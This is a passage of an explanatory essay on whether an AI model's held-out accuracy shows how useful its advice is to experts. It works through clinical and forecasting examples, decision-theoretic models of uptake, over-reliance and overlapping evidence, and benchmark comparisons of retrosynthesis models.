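# Does an AI model's accuracy on held-out data show how useful its advice is to experts?

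## What held-out accuracy measures and what makes advice useful

Many professionals now make decisions with suggestions from an AI model. A doctor enters a patient's symptoms and gets a list of possible diagnoses, or a judge at a bail hearing reads a computed score for the risk that the accused will not return to court. Developers usually test such a model first without anyone using its advice. They run it on past cases that were kept out of its training and whose answers they know, and the share it gets right is its held-out accuracy. The usefulness of its advice is how much better people decide with it than without it, after accounting for the time and effort of reading and checking it. People who buy or approve these systems usually have a figure for held-out accuracy but want to know how useful the advice is.

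### How a held-out test works

Developers build a machine-learning model from a collection of past cases, such as patient records with the final diagnosis attached. They fit the model to some of the cases, the training data, and keep the rest back as held-out data, or the test set. A flexible model can memorise its training cases, including their accidental details, and score perfectly on them without learning anything that applies to new patients. Developers therefore test it on the held-out cases, which stand in for new patients. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, describes the held-out score as an estimate of the average error on a random future example.

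Held-out accuracy is a good estimate of accuracy on future cases only under certain conditions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three sufficient conditions: the held-out cases had no influence on the model, they are independent draws from the same population as the future cases, and there are enough of them. The second condition may well fail when one hospital tests a model on its own records and another hospital installs it. Medical statisticians therefore distinguish internal validation, on patients from the same population as the training data, from external validation, on patients from another place or period.

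The reference label is the answer treated as correct in the test. It may be a biopsy result, a specialist's opinion or a record of what a doctor did, and any fault in it distorts the score.

Accuracy is the share of held-out cases in which the model's answer matches the reference label. When the model gives a ranked list, developers report top-k accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the reference label is among the first k entries. Here are five invented cases with three suggestions each.

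| Case | Reference label | Model's 1st suggestion | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pulmonary embolism | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia | Heart attack |
| B | Appendicitis | Gastroenteritis | Appendicitis | Kidney stone |
| C | Gout | Gout | Joint infection | Pseudogout |
| D | Lupus | Rheumatoid arthritis | Lyme disease | Lupus |
| E | Meningitis | Migraine | Sinusitis | Tension headache |

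The top suggestion is right in cases A and C, so top-1 accuracy is 2/5, or 40%. Top-3 accuracy counts the whole list, which adds cases B and D, so for the same model it is 4/5, or 80%. Real tests can show a similar gap. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the model's list of up to ten diagnoses included the right one in 59% of cases and had it at the top in 29%.

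For a doctor the difference between 40% and 80% is work. In case D she has to pick lupus out of a list that ranks it last, and top-3 accuracy gives the model full credit before she has started. The measure also takes no account of the other entries. Freiesleben and Zezulka show this with ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs that researchers scored by top-5 accuracy. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a list with that breed plus a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan scores perfectly, while a list with two other kinds of schnauzer counts as an error. (How strictly the tester defines a match makes a difference too. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an exact version of top-k accuracy and an approximate one, which also accepts a broader category of the same disease.)

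Many models answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. These models are usually scored by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well they rank cases. For a model that predicts disease, the AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is a separate property. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk will turn out to have the disease.

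A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. It had an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women outside its training data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the order of the patients and the AUC unchanged, but a woman at extremely high risk would then get an estimate below 1% and advice against the extensive operation she needs. Van Calster and colleagues add that no AUC value qualifies a model as useful, and that even good ranking and good calibration together are not enough to decide whether doctors should use it.

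### The advice setting, and usefulness as a comparison of two worlds

When a model advises a professional, the professional makes the decision and is responsible for the result. Professional rules often require this. In Britain, the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, and the Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* does the same. In the United States, some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and is not meant to rely primarily on them.

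Advice is useful in this setting if a particular doctor makes a better decision about a particular patient, or the patient has a better outcome, when she sees the model's list than she would if everything were the same except that the list never appeared. The time and effort she spends on the list must be subtracted from that benefit. If she would have reached the right diagnosis anyway, a correct list didn't help her, and may have slightly slowed her down.

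In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) express this in the notation of causal inference, where D(1) is the decision a person makes with the recommendation and D(0) is the decision the same person makes on the same case without it. No one can observe both, so they show the recommendation in a random selection of cases and use the average decisions with and without it to estimate the averages of D(1) and D(0). A held-out test measures neither, because no one in the test makes a decision.

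The usefulness of a model's advice therefore depends on the user, the interface and the task as well as the model. A list that is redundant for a specialist can be decisive for a junior doctor, but only if the doctor sees it, for example on the ordering screen and not in a tab that no one opens. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the result of any single trial as information about one such combination, not about AI in general.

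The usefulness of advice also depends on the expert who receives it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, study the case where an expert forms a judgement before seeing the model's. Advice can improve that judgement only by contradicting it, and every contradiction takes time to resolve, whether or not the model is right. They argue that a less accurate model can therefore give an expert more useful advice if it is strong where that expert is weak.

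### From a correct prediction to a better outcome

Held-out accuracy measures only how often the model's predictions are correct, and several more things have to happen before a patient benefits from a correct prediction. The software has to show it while the decision is still open. The doctor has to notice it and believe it, while still rejecting predictions that are wrong. Then someone has to act on it, by ordering a test or starting a drug, and the treatment has to work.

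*The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991) sorted the evidence for a new kind of scan into six levels: the technical quality of the image, the accuracy of the diagnosis, the effect on the doctor's thinking, the effect on the treatment plan, the outcome for the patient, and the costs and benefits to society. A held-out test of a diagnostic model provides evidence at the second level, diagnostic accuracy. Success at a lower level is necessary for success at higher levels but does not guarantee it.

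In practice, clinicians do not always accept or act on a system's advice. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review, cites studies in which clinicians overrode from over 50% to 73% of medication alerts, and became less likely to accept alerts as the alerts grew more frequent. Some of those overrides were surely correct, so these are not error rates. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, another review, found that the systems with real clinical benefit tied their output to one specific action. These systems warned of falling blood pressure, which an anaesthetist can treat at once, or marked the endoscopist's field of view during a colonoscopy. Sepsis warnings, which have to pass through several people before anyone treats the patient, had more variable results. Only 13 of the records in that review (4.7%) reported verified measures of workflow.

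The links about belief lend themselves to arithmetic. Call the expert's accuracy without help e and the model's accuracy m. Let u be the uptake, the share of cases with a wrong expert and a right model in which the expert switches to the right answer, and r the over-reliance, the share of cases with a right expert and a wrong model in which the expert switches to a wrong one. If expert and model make their errors independently, a formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives the expert's accuracy with the advice:

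assisted accuracy = e × m + e × (1 − m) × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × m × u

The three terms cover the cases where the expert and the model are both right, where the expert is right and rejects a wrong suggestion, and where the expert is wrong and accepts a right one. If the expert is right 60% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, uptake is 50% and over-reliance is 10%, assisted accuracy is 48% + 10.8% + 16%, or 74.8%. Raising the model's accuracy to 90% increases assisted accuracy to only 77.4%, while raising uptake to 75% with the original model increases it to 82.8%. A held-out test measures the model's accuracy but not uptake or over-reliance.

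### Two questions about the same three numbers

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 participants, mostly nephrologists, on difficult written kidney cases. Top-3 accuracy was 37.2% for doctors without GPT-5 (unaided accuracy), 57.5% for doctors with it (assisted accuracy) and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone on the same cases (model-alone accuracy). The assisted doctors scored so far below the model mostly because they often didn't adopt its correct answers. In 178 answers the doctor began wrong and the model was right, and the doctor switched to a right answer in 85 of them.

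The advice improved accuracy by about 20 points, and the model alone would have scored about 20 points higher still. People often confuse whether the advice helps with whether the model would do better alone. We can tell whether the advice helps by comparing assisted with unaided accuracy. Comparing assisted with model-alone accuracy shows whether the model would do better alone, which bears on whether to automate the task.

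A model's accuracy does not determine how much its advice helps people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that gave online workers a model with 73% accuracy on each of several tasks, using the same interface throughout. The model's advice raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews from 55% to 69%, but they would have done better to let the model decide. On identifying birds, the advice produced a smaller gain, from 81% to 90%, but people and model together did better than either alone, a result known as complementarity.

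Complementarity is not the usual result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with a model outperformed people without one by 0.53 standard deviations on average. In the 171 results that also included the model alone, people with a model did worse than the better of the person alone and the model alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. But where the law or professional rules require a human decision, the comparison that matters is with unaided people, which is how usefulness is defined above.

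### The strong form, the weak form and the case for testing without users

The claim that held-out accuracy shows usefulness has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, if a model is right often enough on held-out cases, experts will decide better with its advice, and no one needs to check that they do. In the weak version, more accurate models only tend to be more useful, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring of two models will usually pick the better adviser.

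The arithmetic above already counts against the strong form of the claim. If the expert is again 60% accurate and the model 80%, an uptake of 5% and an over-reliance of 30% would give an assisted accuracy of 58%, lower than the expert's accuracy alone. Those rates are pessimistic, but a held-out test cannot rule them out. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue more generally that any conclusion beyond the model's error on similar data needs extra premises. To get from a score to a decision rule, they add the premises that the rule reflects what is at stake, treats subgroups fairly and has no harmful effects on the wider system.

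The weak form is better supported. In the formula, assisted accuracy rises with the model's accuracy if uptake and over-reliance stay constant, by about a quarter of a point for each point in the example. Some broad evidence also supports it. Vaccaro and colleagues found in *AutoAnalysis* that people gained more from AI in experiments where the AI alone was stronger than the people. They call this finding exploratory, and it compares experiments with different tasks rather than one group of experts given a better model and another given a worse one.

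Developers still have good reasons to rely on held-out scores, the obvious one being cost. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field relies far too much on testing models without people, but acknowledges that studies with people are much slower and more expensive because researchers have to get ethics approval, recruit and coordinate participants, and measure what they do. Even new test data are expensive, so the field keeps reusing one fixed test set to compare many models, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains.

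A fixed test set also makes results repeatable. Two teams that run the same model on the same cases with the same scoring rule should get nearly the same number, because the result doesn't depend on which doctors take part. A developer can also score ten candidate versions within hours, whereas a trial tests one version, which the company may have replaced by the time the results come out.

Held-out scores have a strong record for comparing models. On ImageNet, the error rate of the best models fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When researchers later rebuilt the test set, the models scored 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* concludes that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not, but warns that this stability does not extend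 to the multi-task tests now common for language models. This supports picking models by held-out score, at least for a single well-defined task. It supports the weak form of the claim only to the extent that models that rank higher on data also give people more help. Kulveit and colleagues would keep the standalone test as a cheap first screen, use simulated users while the design is still changing, and save studies with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment.

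## What decision theory says about accuracy and the value of advice

Picking the model with the higher held-out accuracy makes sense if higher accuracy means more useful advice. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives us a way to check whether it does. We specify how bad each kind of mistake is, what the expert already knows and how she uses the advice, then calculate which model helps her more. Often it is the more accurate model, but under fairly ordinary assumptions it can be the less accurate one.

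### Mistakes that cost different amounts

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a weather forecast's quality, meaning how closely it matches what then happens, from its value, meaning the benefit people gain by using it to make decisions. Held-out accuracy measures quality, while the usefulness of advice is a form of value. Either can be high while the other is low. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which studies how to score forecasts, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always correct but helps almost no one. It also describes a computer forecast that puts thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. This forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, but it might be very valuable to the person writing the public forecast.

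The cost-loss model quantifies the value of a forecast. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a user who will lose an amount L if a bad event happens, unless she pays C in advance to protect herself. Without a forecast, her best option is to protect herself always or never, whichever costs less on average.

Suppose the event is a complication that 10% of patients suffer after an operation, and that a drug always prevents it. C is the cost of giving the drug to one patient, including side effects, and L is the harm of one complication. Model X flags half of the patients who would have the complication and 2% of the others. Model Y flags 90% of those who would have it and 10% of the others. The doctor gives the drug to everyone the model flags.

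| | Model X | Model Y | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.2% | 90% | 90% |
| Patients treated, per 1,000 | 68 | 180 | 0 |
| Complications missed, per 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Average expense if C is a tenth of L | 0.057 | 0.028 | 0.10 |
| Average expense if C is six tenths of L | 0.091 | 0.118 | 0.10 |

Costs are per patient, as fractions of L. For model X and the cheap drug, 68 treatments at 0.1 and 50 complications at 1 add up to 56.8 per 1,000 patients, or 0.057 each. Following model Y costs half as much, although Y is less accurate. With the expensive drug, following Y costs more than following X, and even more than treating nobody. A patient whom Y flags has only a 50% chance of the complication, which is too low to justify a drug that costs six tenths of the harm. The two models do equally well when the drug costs about 0.36 of the harm.

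Accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. In the cost-loss model, a false alarm wastes C, while a miss costs L − C more than protection would have. Those amounts are equal only when C is half of L, so accuracy is the right score for a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5. Real users' ratios may be far from 0.5. Richardson lists ratios from the few studies that have applied the model to actual decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Users with ratios like these would do much better with Y. Many medical decisions are similar. A blood test, for example, costs far less than a missed heart attack.

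The last column of the table also shows a risk of buying a model on accuracy alone. A doctor using a model that never flags a patient would treat nobody, as in that column, yet the model would be 90% accurate, the same as Y. The working group on forecast verification warns that accuracy can mislead in this way for rare events, because it depends mostly on the most common category, usually "no event".

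Much of the trouble comes from turning a probability into a yes or no at the same threshold for everyone. If a calibrated model gives the event a probability p, leaving the patient untreated has an expected loss of p × L and treating her has a cost of C. The doctor should treat when p is above C/L, so doctors with different costs can use different thresholds. Richardson compared a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead with probabilities from a set of forecasts. The yes-or-no forecast had no value for users whose C/L was below 0.2 or above 0.6. The probabilities helped a much wider range of users, and helped all of them more than the yes-or-no forecast did.

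Even for probabilities, no single score serves every user. Richardson gives two skill scores for the same forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on 2% of occasions. The one based on the area under the ROC curve was 0.65, which looks impressive. The one based on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.06, which looks close to useless. Both are correct, but they reflect the value to different users. The Brier figure is the average value for users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios, most of whom gain little from forecasts of a rare event. The ROC figure is close to the value for the users who gain most.

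### When one model is better for everyone

Some comparisons between models do hold for every user, whatever her costs. The statistician David Blackwell found the exact condition in the early 1950s. One signal is at least as good as another for every decision problem if, and only if, someone could imitate the second signal by scrambling the first at random, without learning anything more about the truth. It is easy to see why this is enough. A user with the better signal could always scramble it herself and then do whatever a user with the worse signal would do, so she can't end up worse off. (The harder half of the proof shows that when no such scrambling exists, at least one decision problem favours the other signal.)

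Neither X nor Y passes this test against the other. To imitate X with Y, we would have to ignore some of Y's flags at random until we caught only half of the complications, and the false-alarm rate would still be 5.6%, compared with X's 2%. To imitate Y with X, we would have to add random flags to 80% of the patients X does not flag, and nearly all of those flags would be false alarms. A third model that caught 90% of complications with a 2% false-alarm rate would satisfy Blackwell's condition against both, so no user would have a reason to prefer X or Y to it.

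Accuracy can stay the same when a model's advice is scrambled. Suppose a software fault deletes half of Y's flags at random, so that Y catches 45% of complications with 5% false alarms. Its accuracy is still 90%, because half of Y's flags were false alarms and deleting flags at random therefore corrects as many errors as it introduces. By Blackwell's condition, the faulty version is no better for anyone who uses it sensibly, and it is much worse for a doctor with the cheap drug, whose average expense rises from 0.028 to 0.064.

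Murphy concluded that the relation between a weather forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as quality rises if we reduce quality to a single number. Blackwell's condition avoids this problem by comparing everything the two signals reveal about the event. However, the form above applies to a user with no other information, and an expert has her own knowledge of the case.

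### What the expert already knows

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) starts from the value of a signal to someone who uses it perfectly. Without a signal, the best she can do is take the same action in every case. The value of a signal S, written v(S), is how much her expected loss falls when she can let her action depend on S. It is never negative, because she can ignore a worthless signal.

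Let A be the model's output and H everything the expert knows about the case. Then v(A) is the value of the model's output by itself, v(H) is the value of the expert's own knowledge, and v(A,H) is the value of having both. The marginal value of the model to this expert is

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

This is one way to measure complementary information, by how much it improves decisions. A rising score on a fixed held-out test is evidence that v(A) is rising. Advice can improve the expert's decisions by at most v(A|H), and Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of v(A|H) to v(A) can be zero or any positive number.

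The ratio is near zero when the model repeats what the expert already knows. A model that picks up the same signs in an X-ray as a radiologist may be very accurate and very valuable to a doctor who can't read X-rays, but its marginal value to the radiologist is close to zero. If a new version scores higher because it detects those signs better, v(A) rises and v(A|H) hardly changes.

Amin and colleagues' example of a very large ratio uses a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. The doctor and the model each detect 70% of patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't, and they rely on separate evidence. If one of them flags a patient and we don't know the other's verdict, the chance that she has the disease is 6.5%, because false alarms among the 999 healthy patients far outnumber the true cases. If both flag her, the chance is 83.1%.

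Now suppose that treatment is worthwhile only at probabilities above 50%. Neither the model's flag nor the doctor's would justify treatment by itself, so each has zero value alone. In cost-loss terms, with C at half of L, the two together achieve about 39% of the benefit of perfect foresight. The model therefore looks worthless when its value is measured alone, even though the doctor could never justify treatment without it.

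The two examples differ in how much of the model's evidence the expert already has. (Statisticians can estimate the marginal value from records of past decisions, as *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does.) To study overlap in general, Amin and colleagues imagine an expert who has to estimate an unknown number about which there are many small, equally reliable clues. The expert has seen some of the clues and the model has seen some. The overlap is the share of the model's clues that the expert has also seen.

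If an expert weighs all the evidence perfectly, a stronger model always helps her more at a given overlap, and more overlap always reduces the help she gets from a model of a given strength. The more she already knows, the less any model adds.

They also argue that overlap should stay roughly constant between versions of a model, because if the developers keep drawing clues at random from the same stock of data, the proportions of new and redundant clues stay fixed. This supports using accuracy to choose among successive versions of one model. The argument fails when the model gains a new kind of data, such as readings from a new sensor, or when doctors change what they look at. Random drawing is also a simplification.

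### Good information, used badly

Advice can make real users worse off, although it can't harm a perfect user. *What is the true value of forecasts?* describes the traditional models of forecast value as a best case, in which users are hyperrational and know exactly how good the forecasts are. Such models set a benchmark but don't measure what actual users gain. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, are more pessimistic. They think the relation between accuracy and value is so complex that theory can do little more than identify the sources of that complexity, and that forecasters have to measure value by working closely with users.

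Amin and colleagues do get one exact result for imperfect users:

gain from advice = v(A|H) − behavioural penalty

The behavioural penalty is the average distance between what the expert decides and what a perfect user with the same information would decide. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the expert would have done better without the advice, even though the advice contained information. The equation holds for a family of loss functions that includes squared error.

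One way to incur the penalty is correlation neglect, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection because of a high white-cell count. She then sees that the model also suggests an infection, and she becomes much more confident, as if a second test had come back positive. But the model's suggestion was based on the same white-cell count, so she has counted one result twice. Amin and colleagues cite experiments on belief formation and on financial decisions in which people make this mistake.

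In the clue model, the strength of evidence is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Suppose an expert's own evidence and general background knowledge, such as how common each disease is, each have strength 1. Her expected squared error without advice is then 0.500. Suppose she also gets advice from an AI model whose evidence has strength 0.5 and which shares 85% of its clues with her. If she used the advice perfectly, her error would fall slightly, to 0.496. If she treated the AI model's evidence as independent of her own, her error would rise to 0.536. The marginal value of the advice is therefore 0.004, and the penalty for treating the evidence as independent is 0.040.

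The same formulas give three patterns, depending on the overlap. For the same expert, the table shows which arrangement has the lowest expected error at each overlap as the model gets stronger.

| Overlap | Expert alone is best | Expert with advice is best | Model alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Strength below 1.55 | Strength above 1.55 |
| 67% | Strength below 0.68 | Strength 0.68 to 1.10 | Strength above 1.10 |
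| 85% | Strength below 1 | Never | Strength above 1 |

When the expert has seen less than half of the model's clues, advice helps her however weak the model is, because it contains enough new evidence to outweigh the double counting. At intermediate overlap, advice from a weak model does harm and advice from a stronger one helps. At high overlap (above 75% for this expert), the expert alone does best if the model is weak and the model alone does best if it is stronger, so the expert with advice is never the best of the three.

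Usefulness, as defined earlier, depends only on whether the expert does better with the advice than without it. So at 67% overlap, a model of strength 1.2 still gives useful advice, even though the model alone would do better than the expert with its advice. The minimum strength for useful advice rises with the expert's own knowledge, so a model that helps a junior doctor could make a specialist do worse, given the same overlap and habit of double counting.

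Within the harmful range, a better model can increase the expert's error. At 85% overlap, her error grows as the model's strength rises from 0 to about 0.52, because she gives the model more weight as it improves and most of its evidence is evidence she has already used. Beyond that point, further improvement reduces the error. This is the clearest theoretical case of accuracy and usefulness moving in opposite directions, but it rests on strong assumptions. The expert knows exactly how reliable she and the model are, and her only mistake is counting the shared evidence twice. No one had measured overlap in a real domain when Amin and colleagues wrote, and they name that as work still to do. The 50% line is best read as a sign that overlap matters a great deal, not as a cut-off for buying software.

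Bad advice can also lead people to ignore the good advice that follows. Roulston and Smith added this effect to the cost-loss model for weather warnings by assuming that users obey a smaller share of warnings when more of them are false alarms. If everyone always obeyed, the forecaster should issue a warning whenever the probability of the event exceeded C/L, which is 10% when protection costs a tenth of the loss. In the simplest case they consider, the share of users who obey equals the warning threshold. Solving their equation for the same C/L then gives a best threshold of about 59%. The exact figure depends on that simplifying assumption, but it shows that a false alarm can do far more harm than one wasted precaution, an effect the plain cost-loss model leaves out.

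### Counting the cases where advice changes the answer

For decisions with a right answer, we can do the accounting case by case. Advice improves accuracy when the expert is wrong, the model is right and she switches. It reduces accuracy when she is right, the model is wrong and she switches. With u for uptake and r for over-reliance, as before:

assisted accuracy = P(expert right) + u × P(expert wrong, model right) − r × P(expert right, model wrong)

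A hypothetical expert is right in 70 of 100 cases and has an uptake of 0.5 and an over-reliance of 0.1. She can use one of two models, model P, which is right in 80 cases, or model Q, which is right in 75.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model gets right | 80 | 75 |
| Of the expert's 30 errors, the model is right in | 15 | 28 |
| Of the expert's 70 right answers, the model is wrong in | 5 | 23 |
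| Gained through uptake | 7.5 | 14 |
| Lost through over-reliance | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Assisted accuracy | 77 | 81.7 |

The less accurate model adds 11.7 points and the more accurate one adds 7. A little algebra shows why. Write g for the share of all cases in which the expert is wrong and the model is right, m for the model's accuracy and e for the expert's. The formula then becomes

gain = r × (m − e) + (u − r) × g

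For this expert, each extra point of model accuracy is worth 0.1 points, and each extra point of g is worth another 0.4. Which cases the model gets right matters much more than how many it gets right because of u − r, her skill at telling good advice from bad. A held-out test measures m. We could also calculate g if we had the expert's own answers on the same cases, but most test sets don't include them.

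This analysis assumes that the expert never abandons a right answer when the model agrees with it, and that when both are wrong, their disagreement never leads her to the right answer. It also assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that reading the advice takes no time or effort. The comparison of P and Q further assumes that uptake and over-reliance are the same for both models, which is the assumption I expect to fail first.

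Model Q is wrong in about a third of the cases that the expert gets right, so she might well stop following its advice. If her uptake for Q fell below a third while everything else stayed the same, P would be the better adviser. Q's advantage is also smaller with less discerning experts. With the average rates in *Beyond AI advice*, an uptake of 34% and an over-reliance of 20%, assisted accuracy would be 74.1% with P and 74.9% with Q.

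The formula also needs the expert to have her own answer before she sees the model's. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real settings the advice arrives with the case, so there is no first answer to record. They calculate final accuracy as the share of cases in which the person follows correct advice plus the share in which she overrides wrong advice. If a model is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions and a person follows it on 7 of the 10, she gets all ten right by overriding the three wrong recommendations, but only four right by overriding three correct ones. The model's accuracy and the rate at which she follows it are the same in both cases.

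If the expert and the model make errors independently, the accounting formula reduces to the one in the previous section, which needs only their separate accuracies. For the same expert, with uptake back at 0.5 and over-reliance at 0.1, it gives 80.6% with an 80% accurate model and 79.5% with a 75% accurate one. So under independence the more accurate model helps more, and Q's advantage over P came entirely from which cases each model got wrong. *Beyond AI advice* assumes independence for simplicity, but real errors probably overlap to some extent, since a blurred scan is hard for both a radiologist and a model.

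### Training a model to be a good adviser

If accuracy is the wrong target, developers could train a model directly for the quality of the final decision. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried this for a simple kind of teamwork. The user either accepts the model's recommendation or ignores it and solves the case herself. A correct decision earns one point, a mistake loses points, and solving the case herself loses a fixed amount for the effort. A rational user accepts the recommendation when the model's stated confidence is high enough that solving the case herself isn't worth the effort.

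In Bansal and colleagues' main setting, the user is always right when she solves a case herself, but the effort loses the team half a point, and a mistake loses it one point. She therefore accepts the model's advice only when its confidence is at least 75%. Below that she ignores the advice, so its accuracy doesn't affect the team's score, but ordinary training still tries to improve the model on those cases. The researchers instead trained models to maximise the team's expected score, which pushed them to be confident and correct on more cases but made them worse on the rest. On one artificial dataset, the expected score with a simple linear model rose from 0.52 to about 0.61, while the model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%.

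The results on real data are much weaker than the title suggests. The expected score depends on the model's own stated probabilities. When Bansal and colleagues instead counted the points that the simulated teams actually earned, the retrained models did worse than the ordinary ones on all four real datasets (lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital). An exhaustive search through simplified versions of the data found models that earned more than the most accurate one, but on the real datasets the gains were tiny or vanished on new cases. The study had no human participants. The answer to the title's question changed from "No" in the 2020 preprint to "not necessarily" in the published abstract, which fits the evidence better.

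Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, address the worry that an adviser like model Q, which is strong where the expert is weak, may lose her trust. They assume that a person keeps her own answer when she feels confident. When she is unsure, she follows the model with a probability equal to how often it agrees with her in the cases where she is confident. A model can therefore be designed to earn her trust by agreeing with her in those cases, or to help in the cases where she needs it. They prove that, when these two aims call for different models, no single model can be the best at both.

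They tested the idea on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. The person's accuracy was 65.1%. The team results come from simulations based on real people's answers and confidence.

| How the model was trained | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|
| For its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| To agree with confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
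| To be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| For team accuracy, as a single model | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| As a pair that switches between agreeing and complementing | 82.6% | 75.1% |

In the third row, a model that is less accurate than the person, and almost nine points less accurate than the standard model, is a slightly better adviser than the standard model. But the most accurate model in the table is also the best adviser, so the experiment hardly shows that accuracy is a bad guide overall. Amin, Yin and Khanna also stopped training early, at about human accuracy, to leave room for people to contribute. The differences might be smaller with fully trained models.

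### When accuracy is a good guide

Theory most clearly supports choosing by accuracy when an update corrects some of the old version's errors and introduces no new ones. If uptake and over-reliance stay the same, such an update can't lower assisted accuracy. Each newly correct case adds u if the expert was wrong about it and r if she was right. For the expert above, five such cases in 100 would add between 0.5 and 2.5 points. An update that raises total accuracy but breaks some cases the old version got right could lower assisted accuracy.

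Accuracy is also a good guide for an expert who can't tell good advice from bad. Her uptake and over-reliance are equal, so the term (u − r) × g disappears and the gain is r × (m − e). Only the model's accuracy matters then, and a model less accurate than she is will make her less accurate. If she copies every answer, her accuracy equals the model's. Held-out accuracy therefore best predicts assisted accuracy when the expert contributes the least, which is a problem in the many settings where her judgement is the whole reason for keeping her.

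Whether the more accurate of two models gives more useful advice also depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake and on how much of the models' evidence the expert already has. The more accurate model should catch at least as many events with no more false alarms, or else missed events and false alarms should be about equally harmful. The proportion of evidence that the expert already has should also be about the same for both models. A hospital comparing two versions of one model, trained on the same kind of records, can reasonably hope that most of these conditions hold. It has much less reason to hope so if one model uses the scan that the radiologist has just read and the other uses ten years of blood tests that she has never looked at.

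## What a held-out test can show before any expert sees the output

A hospital can check some of these conditions before any doctor uses the model, but held-out accuracy alone is not enough. The meaning of that figure depends on where the labels came from, how long the model's lists are and which cases the developers put in the test.

### Labels that record what someone did

Chemists usually plan how to make a new molecule by working backwards, which they call retrosynthesis. They choose a reaction that would produce the target, then look for ways to make that reaction's ingredients, and continue until they reach chemicals they can buy. A single-step retrosynthesis model takes a target molecule and gives a ranked list of possible ingredient sets for the reaction that would produce it.

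Developers usually report such a model's top-k accuracy on USPTO-50K, a collection of reactions from US patents. In *When Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Zagribelnyy, Ilin and colleagues (2026) point out that the test set has about 5,000 target molecules and typically accepts one set of ingredients for each, although chemists could make most of them in several ways. Each label records the ingredients one chemist used, so the score measures how well the model imitates that chemist's choice, and a different suggestion counts as an error even if it would work better.

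*SureRoute* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a target molecule for which the obvious plan is to join two fragments through an oxygen atom. The plan fails because one fragment also has an acid group that reacts more readily, so the fragments would join in the wrong place. All seven specialised models in the study ranked this plan first, as did two of the three general language models. The third, Claude Opus 4.8, suggested a different reaction that should work. The reference route differed from both, so the workable suggestion and the failing plan both counted as misses.

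The same study covered 350 molecules from industrial projects. Chemists checked each model's top suggestion, looking for reactions that would probably go wrong. Here are four of the models.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Top suggestion unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGAN | 30.9% | 45.7% | 14.3% |
| LocalRetro | 30.9% | 49.1% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.9% | 50.9% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0% | 54.0% | 18.9% |

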